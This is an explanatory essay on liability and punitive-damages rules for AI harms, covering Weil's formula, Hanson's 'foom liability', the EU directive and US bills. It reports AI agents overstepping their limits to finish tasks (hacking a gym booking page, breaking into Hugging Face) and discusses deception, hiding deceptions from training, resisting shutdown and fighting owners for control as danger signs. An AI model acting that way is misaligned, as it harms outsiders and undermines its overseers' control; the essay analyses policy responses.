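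Here the agent interfered with an outsider's computer system and harmed a stranger in order to finish an ordinary task. The obvious precautions are to train agents not to exploit security flaws without permission and to block them when they try. Both would also make a serious cyberattack less likely, so the elasticity is probably high. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to finish an assigned task, so the connection is more than speculative. But the account comes mainly from the user, and a flaw in a gym's booking page may take very little skill to exploit. The incident is evidence of what the agent would do to finish a task, but a court would need separate tests of the model to learn how much damage it could do.

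The damages could still be tiny. Under the formula, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is N/CT multiplied by the relative elasticity. Suppose that releasing a popular model creates $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, and that its users are together expected to suffer or cause $50 million of payable harm. If a place in the class is worth $30 and the gym case has five times the average elasticity, the person who lost the place would receive $300 in punitive damages, which is too little for anyone to sue over. The formula ties the award to the size of the injury, so a very revealing incident that does little harm produces only a small award. A near miss that injures nobody produces no award, because there is no claimant.

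### Hanson's danger signs

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes extra damages for such incidents. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system that is improving itself suddenly becomes enormously powerful, its goals change, and its owners notice nothing until they can no longer stop it. Hanson observes that foom requires many specific things to happen, so for each such disaster there should be many cases in which only some of them happen, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners have to pay heavily for those cases, and more for closer misses, they will also work to prevent the disaster.

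Hanson's formula for damages, with k as the number of danger signs that contributed to the harm, is:

D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, and policymakers would choose both. There are eight danger signs:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it had a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
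- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property from someone other than its owner.

Hanson gives no values for M and F. If M were $10,000 and F were 2, OpenAI would owe about $40,000 for the eggs, because Operator was an agent with a wide range of tasks. Damages in the gym case would be about $80,000 if a place on a waitlist counts as stolen property. A $10 million harm with all eight signs would bring damages of about $2.6 billion. Those damages would reach the $10 billion of the earlier example if F were about 2.4.

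Unlike Weil's formula, the fixed sum M gives someone a reason to sue over a trivial but alarming incident. Courts would also have to establish only what happened, without estimating probabilities. But the rule treats all eight signs as equally serious, although an AI that fights its owners for control is surely more worrying than one with a wide range of tasks. Most AI agents now on sale have a wide range of tasks, so the first factor of four would apply to almost any mistake they made.

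Hanson is less worried than many people about near-term disaster, and offers the rule as a compromise that would bring large benefits if the danger is high and cost little if it is low. That holds for incidents with six or seven signs, which would hardly ever happen if the danger were small. But $40,000 for a carton of eggs is a cost even if foom is impossible, so a legislature would probably want a small M, or no multiplier until several of the rarer signs appeared.

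The proposal has some support from people much more pessimistic than Hanson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, replied that if the rule applied worldwide, "I could see it actually helping". A LessWrong writer, whose post is also called *Foom Liability*, at first thought the rule would amount to a near-total ban on human-level AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on a ban or a pause.

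Both proposals raise the question of who should receive the money. Paying victims $20 million for a $100,000 injury gives people a reason to get injured, or at least to exaggerate their injuries. Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims. An early version of Weil's article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests paying part of it into an AI safety fund. But if claimants received none of it, they would have no reason to spend money proving the larger risk.

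### Charging more for ordinary accidents

A simpler rule would charge extra damages for every ordinary accident, whether or not it revealed a larger risk. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model this for products that can work partly without their users, such as self-driving cars. In their model, AI can cause ordinary accidents that injure outsiders, and may also create a risk of extreme harm that the company could not fully pay for. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can stop them from giving products too much autonomy, and that society can gain from this even if companies then do less research.

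Suppose that every million kilometres of self-driving leads to one $100,000 accident and carries another $50,000 of expected loss from a software flaw that might one day crash the whole fleet. If the company pays $150,000 for each accident, its costs match the total risk, and it will switch off self-driving on roads where the benefit is too small to justify that risk. Now suppose that a $1 million test would find and remove the flaw. The test would not change the number of ordinary accidents, so the company would pay the same damages and have no financial reason to run it.

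Chen and Hua reach a similar conclusion about research. Liability can produce the right balance when research reduces AI's general risk, but it cannot fully do so when research targets the extreme risk. In the Economic Journal version, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better (Chen and Hua).

Weil's formula is designed to reward a company for removing the flaw, which a flat surcharge does not do, because removing it would lower N and therefore the award. The formula has this advantage only if a court can tell that the company has removed the flaw. A court that could not measure N would impose something close to a flat surcharge, with the same weakness.

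### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts could not award most of these sums today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages that a jury had added to $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards of more than about nine times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. In the example with the 1% and 1-in-10,000 risks, this would limit punitive damages to about $90 million, less than 1% of the $10 billion required. The ratio in Weil's drug trial example is 200 to 1.

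The size of the compensation therefore matters greatly to defendants. Law Journal Newsletters' *An Economist Defends Against Punitive Damages* (2008) suggests that a rigorous analysis of the claimant's actual loss may be the best defence. An AI developer could use the same strategy, which would work particularly well where the harm was small.

The best precedent for Weil's argument is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). An energy company made a baseless claim to oil and gas rights, and its opponent spent $19,000 on legal costs to defeat it. The Supreme Court let $10 million in punitive damages stand, more than 500 times the compensation for those costs, partly because the scheme could have cost the opponent millions of dollars if it had succeeded. Courts may therefore consider potential as well as actual harm when they set punitive damages.

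But in 2007, in a smoker's widow's case against Philip Morris, the Court explained that by potential harm it meant harm to the claimant. It also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would fall into that group. A person injured in the drug trial could ask the court to consider that the system might have killed them, but probably not that it might have killed a million others. This restriction seems a bigger obstacle than the ratio, because *State Farm* left some room for larger multiples when a particularly bad act causes a small economic loss.

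State law adds another obstacle, since claimants usually have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages. Weil expects that to be impossible in most AI cases and wants to drop the requirement, as law-and-economics scholars such as Calandrillo have long recommended. He thinks state courts have the power to do this. But in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he acknowledges that courts have no precedent for calculating punitive damages from a harm that never happened. He adds that they could not easily make an exception for AI alone, so the change would affect every kind of negligence case.

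Existing law may already allow extra damages in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan writes that punitive damages might well be justified if a developer knew of a highly significant risk and released the model regardless. He also thinks a developer would expose itself to them by arguing in court that it had no way to make a dangerous model safer. A record of earlier escapes or break-ins could help prove that the developer knew of the risk, although the award would still have to stay within the constitutional limits.

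A legislature could drop the malice requirement for AI cases only, but it could not override the Supreme Court on due process. A civil penalty that the state collects after an incident reveals a larger risk might work better. The rule about strangers to the lawsuit would matter much less, because the state represents the public, but courts would still review the penalty for excessiveness.

### Asking a jury for a probability

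Even if the law allowed such awards, a jury would have to estimate the expected loss from a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests that experts list ways the system could have caused one. For each, they would use tests to estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. If there is a 10% chance that a model can disable a national power grid, and a 0.1% chance that it would do so if able, the probability is 1 in 10,000. If the loss would be $1 trillion, this adds $100 million to N. The total is a minimum, because the experts will not have thought of everything. Weil would also have them consider warning signs such as deception, resistance to being shut down and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

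The award would be as sensitive to these probabilities as Trout's proposed fee is. If the developer's expert in the example puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million and the claimant's expert puts it at 1 in 1,000, the award could be anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion, and nothing in the trial would show which expert was right.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate like this, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator deciding how strict a safety rule should be has to assume how large the danger is before the system has failed, whereas a jury knows how it failed. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation because it seems to avoid guesswork, but a weaker one to the worry about inconsistency. A regulator makes one estimate for everybody, while different juries could make very different estimates for the same model.

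Weil's accounts of how jurors should use their better information are also in some tension. In the Lawfare essay, he counts it as an advantage that the failure will reveal something about how risky the system was. In his explanation of the formula, he says that the failure may help experts choose which possibilities to study, but should not change the probabilities they assign. N has to be what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer released the system. That standard is fair, but jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived and injured 100 people will find it hard to apply, and are likely to overestimate how dangerous the system seemed at release.

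If juries regularly set awards too high, developers will hold back systems that would have done more good than harm. Weil responds to the general worry about lost benefits by saying that governments can reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. That may be right in principle, but it doesn't correct a jury's overestimate of the risk.

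The awards would also be an erratic way to charge for risk. In the main example, 99 releases in 100 would cost the developer nothing extra and the other would cost it $10 billion, while the fee Trout has proposed would charge it $100 million for every training run. A perfectly rational company would treat the two alike, but managers may well ignore a 1% chance of ruin, and the fee would give them a figure to reduce each year. Compulsory insurance could remove much of the variation by turning the possible award into a regular premium, but the insurer would have to predict both how likely the small harm was and what a jury would say about the catastrophe. In a talk that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced for February 2026, Weil combined strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

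### Suppressed warnings and missing ones

Weil's rule makes visible failures very expensive, which gives companies a reason to make failures less visible. In the main example, a firm that eliminated the $10 million harm would save $100 million in expected punitive damages even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, while society would be only $100,000 better off. Weil allows for this exception, saying that a precaution that leaves N unchanged lowers expected punitive damages only if it eliminates the payable harm altogether.

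Companies could also pay victims to keep quiet. If the injured people settled for $3 billion and signed confidentiality agreements, the firm would still have a reason to be careful, but other developers, regulators and insurers would learn nothing about the failure.

If training only taught a model to hide its deceptions better, the small harms would become rarer while the risk of a large one grew. The elasticity would then be negative, and an award based on the small harm would encourage the developer to train in a way that raises the larger risk.

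Weil's standard for N includes what the developer should have known about the risk as well as what it did know, so a firm could not lower the award by refusing to test its model. It could still avoid the award entirely if nobody found out about the harm, and the rule would therefore need separate penalties for concealment.

The number of warnings matters even if every company is honest. In the table, only the frequency of small harms changes, while the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe stays at 1 in 10,000 and the developer is assumed to have $5 billion to lose.

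| Small harms per catastrophe | Award needed for each | Share of the catastrophic risk the developer would bear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | All of it |
| 100 | $10 billion | About half |
| 10 | $100 billion | About 5% |
| 1 | $1 trillion | About 0.5% |

The award is supposed to get around a developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe, but when warnings are rare the developer cannot pay the award either. Insurance would help. The LessWrong post on foom liability recommends that the most ambitious developers carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover, and the upper figure would cover the award if there were ten warnings per catastrophe. The AI insurance policies now on sale are too small to change any row of the table noticeably.

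Courts can award these extra damages only if a smaller version of the catastrophe happens first. Weil accepts this limit in the Lawfare essay and in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. But he sees no strong reason to think that such warning shots will be rare. He is probably right about cyberattacks by AI agents, since several break-ins have already done limited damage in 2026. But an engineered disease might give no one grounds to sue before the pandemic itself.

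## Liability rules enacted and proposed

Judges or legislatures would have to change the law of damages to adopt Weil's formula. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly worked on the more basic question of who is liable for AI harm and on what standard. Their rules differ in whether they treat small and large harms alike. A rule that covers losses of any size requires no forecast of how large AI harms will become, while one that starts or stops applying at 100 deaths treats catastrophe as a separate problem.

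### The European Union's rule for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software.

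Liability is strict, but the claimant must show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or the software obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. This resembles the rule Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence cases. If one company builds another's defective model into its product, both can be liable, and neither can avoid liability through a contract with the victim.

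Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim by themselves. Moffatt's lost fare would not qualify, nor would a job applicant's rejection by a biased tool.

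Within those limits, the directive treats small and large harms alike. The previous version let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect, at €70 million or more, but the new one allows no such cap. The new directive keeps a defence that could matter most for large harms, under which a developer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. It would rarely protect the developer of a chatbot that makes things up, because that fault is well known, but it might protect a developer whose system causes the first catastrophe of its kind.

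In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its system did. These rules would have helped victims of discrimination, such as rejected applicants. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these victims must still rely on ordinary discrimination law.

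### American bills on AI agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the main federal law against hacking. Under the bill, as described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

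Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design, which is a much harder test to meet than "should have known." Recklessness usually means knowing about a danger and ignoring it. A "should have known" test would also cover a developer whose staff carelessly overlooked a security alert, but criminal penalties for carelessness alone are unusual.

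The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the existing hacking law, lets some victims sue. They usually need at least $5,000 in losses within a year, but these can include the cost of investigating an attack, which negligence law often does not cover. The act also expressly bars suits over negligently designed software, so the new bill would have to change that to let victims sue careless developers. If the $5,000 minimum stayed, Hugging Face could probably sue, but the person who lost a place in the pilates class could not.

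Liability under the bill depends more on what the agent did than on how much damage followed. The same rule would cover an agent that breaks into a gym's booking system and one that shuts down a hospital, which fits the view that small and large failures can share a cause.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that hacking laws can be hard to apply to agents because they require proof of intent. He suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents, with strict liability for serious injury or death (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to.

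A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

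An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products regardless of the size of the harm. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for a claim under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Deployers could be liable if they modified or misused a system, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A loss large enough to bankrupt the developer could therefore leave the deployer to pay.

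### Strict liability for catastrophe only

The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026, meaning a text that legislatures can adopt. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that it would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models strictly liable if a model causes any of these:

- the death of 100 or more people;
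- serious injury to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and exempts deployers, universities and users. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them, and the developers would then split the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that released a model for download would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of that model. It could not require its customers by contract to cover its liability, or defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly.

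Harms below the threshold would stay under existing law. Victims' families would generally have to prove carelessness or a defect if an attack killed 90 people and did no other qualifying damage, but not if it killed 100. The institute justifies the proposal by comparing frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals. But those activities carry strict liability for small accidents too, so the comparison supports strict liability better than it supports the threshold.

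The threshold may also be easier to reach than it looks, because the bill adds up harm over any 12-month period. A chatbot with 500 million users would reach 100 deaths if it caused one death a year for every 5 million users. Victims would still have to prove that the chatbot caused each death, but if they did, a rule written for catastrophes could apply to harm that builds up across many separate incidents. Adding up harm this way avoids the main weakness of California's "single incident" definition.

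The institute's summary does not mention a requirement to carry insurance. Without one, the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example would have a reason under strict liability to buy only the basic safety regime.

### Bills that would limit liability

The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 has a similar threshold but the opposite effect. It would protect developers from liability only if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that had published its reports would therefore owe victims nothing for harm caused by carelessness.

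With such a shield, the $5 billion developer saves nothing in damages by buying even the basic regime, so it has no financial reason to buy it unless a court would call the omission reckless. If it doesn't buy the regime, society's expected cost rises from $2.01 billion to $4 billion. Supporters could reply that liability deters such a firm only weakly, and that the public learns something from published reports before a disaster. But a company can publish an accurate report about a dangerous model and still release the model.

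A federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect AI developers from ordinary claims, but not from claims of recklessness or wilful misconduct. NBC News reported that it would make doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals ultimately responsible for the advice they give with AI. This is sensible when a professional can check the AI's answer, but less so when no professional could reasonably detect the error.

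Congress could also limit liability by overriding state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) described negotiations over a bill that would create a federal duty to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws, though no text was public. A draft House bill would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This ban would probably block a state from adopting the Future of Life Institute's bill, but it might not affect ordinary negligence law, because that law is not aimed at AI.

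### The same failures under different rules

The table applies three of these rules to cases discussed earlier. The answers are inferences from the published terms and assume the model is powerful enough for the institute's bill to cover it.

| Failure | EU directive | Hawley–Murphy bill | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | No | No | No |
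| A chatbot encourages one suicide | Yes, if it was defective | No | No, unless deaths reach 100 in a year |
| A man uses a chatbot to plan a gas attack that kills 60 | Yes, if it was defective | No | Only if at least 500 others are seriously injured |
| An agent hacks a grid operator and blacks out a city | For deaths and injuries, not lost sales | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty update sends $2.4 billion to the wrong accounts | No, because only individuals can claim | No | Only if lost money counts as property damage |

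All three rules cover the misdirected payments and the biased hiring tool poorly, although the payments could cost billions and the hiring tool might cost each victim a few thousand dollars. The rules exclude these cases more for the type of loss than for its size, so a legislature that only lowered the threshold for catastrophe would still leave most of the victims without a claim.

### The case against broad liability

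The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American innovation has depended on limits to tort liability. Software developers have mostly avoided it because they disclaim responsibility in contracts and courts have no settled standard of care for them. Ball fears that applying tort law rigorously to software could end decades of growth. He also says that vaccines and rocket launches benefited from liability waivers.

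These examples support limited liability less than they seem to, because both combine protection for the company with another source of payment for outsiders. American rocket companies and their customers waive claims against each other, but people on the ground can still sue, and the law requires launch companies to insure against those claims. People injured by Covid vaccines could apply to a government compensation programme.

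Ball proposes dividing most losses by contract. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms to suit each use, so a florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. Developers would be shielded from tort claims in exchange for taking part. Customers would know in advance what they would receive, instead of depending on a jury. The companies with misdirected payments would be better off than under present law if they could negotiate for more than a refund of their fees.

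The best reply to the essay is a reader's comment that the hardest cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Li and colleagues found that most recorded generative AI incidents harmed people who were not using the system. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. But outsiders take no part in the negotiation, so they would depend on those minimum terms for nearly all the protection that tort law gives them now.

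Ball accepts that contracts would not suit catastrophic risks, such as an accidental pandemic from AI-assisted research. He thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters, because managers tend not to think about extreme costs. For these risks, he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards that protect companies that meet them. Like the Future of Life Institute, he treats small and large harms differently, but he would rely on liability least for catastrophic harms, while the institute would rely on it most for those.

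Other critics worry about the burden on American industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Lawsuits are a particular problem for small developers because they are expensive even to win. A startup with $2 million in the bank that spends $500,000 defending itself loses a quarter of its money, even if it did nothing wrong.

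Developers who release models for anyone to download lose control of them and may earn nothing from them. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that open models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Making developers liable for every later version could have much the same effect as a ban.

Lawmakers can meet part of this objection by limiting who is covered, as the EU does for non-commercial open-source software and the institute's bill does for startups and universities. Exempting all downloadable models would go too far, because it would strengthen companies' existing incentive to choose the riskier release. A computing threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computing power.

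### Relying on existing law

Others think courts can adapt without a new statute. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because security lawsuits have mostly targeted companies that lost customers' data rather than the developers of the faulty software.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that product law has repeatedly adapted to new dangers. Buyers could once usually sue only the seller they had a contract with. After cars made defective products much more dangerous, a New York court let an injured driver sue the manufacturer. Courts later introduced strict liability for some defects in mass-produced goods, partly because consumers could not see what went wrong inside a factory.

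Sharkey argues that courts should classify AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Under this approach, the possibility of large harms would strengthen the claims of people with smaller injuries. At least one court has moved toward treating AI as a product. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide.

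Sharkey also argues that developers can be liable for what others do with their models, citing a Supreme Court case about turbines that were sold without asbestos parts and later fitted with other companies' asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine manufacturer could still have a duty to warn. Sharkey compares this to an image generator that people retrain to produce sexual images of children. The comparison is imperfect, because the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, and an image generator does not require that retraining. The ruling was also about maritime law, so state courts need not follow it.

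Sharkey's best argument is that lawsuits produce information. A drug company tests a medicine on a limited group, and some side effects appear only after many more people take it. The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to keep looking for them, and regulators can use what it finds to set better rules. Sharkey sees product liability as a way to manage AI until regulators know enough, and eventually as a complement to regulation. She discussed the subject again with the tort scholar Kenneth Abraham in *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, a podcast recorded in November 2026.

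This argument works well for failures that injure many people separately, such as chatbots that worsen users' mental illness. It works less well for a disaster with no smaller version, since there would be no earlier lawsuits for regulators to learn from. The case for waiting on the courts therefore depends partly on whether small AI failures predict large ones.

The Institute for Law & AI told senators in a statement that courts decide only the cases before them and may respond slowly, and that existing law will not sufficiently deter criminal misuse. Congress can act before anyone is hurt, but it may write a rule for the wrong danger because, unlike a court, it will not know what harm occurred.

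### How experts rated the alternatives

Audits, standards and other measures are alternatives to liability for preventing catastrophe. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), RAND researchers asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

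The experts were most positive about voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and least positive about heavier regulation, such as mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards. The published summary does not list liability in either group. The experts were uncertain whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the final round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them.

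These results are weak evidence about which measures would work best if a government adopted them. The experts considered comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, so they may have ranked a measure low because they did not expect Congress to pass it. They also answered in January and February 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in and the Senate hearing that followed it.

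Romanosky and colleagues, who favor disclosure, recommend legal protection for researchers who look for dangers in AI systems. A legislature could combine that protection with full liability for the companies that build the systems. Outsiders could then report a flaw without being sued, and a developer that ignored the report would find it harder to deny knowing about the flaw.
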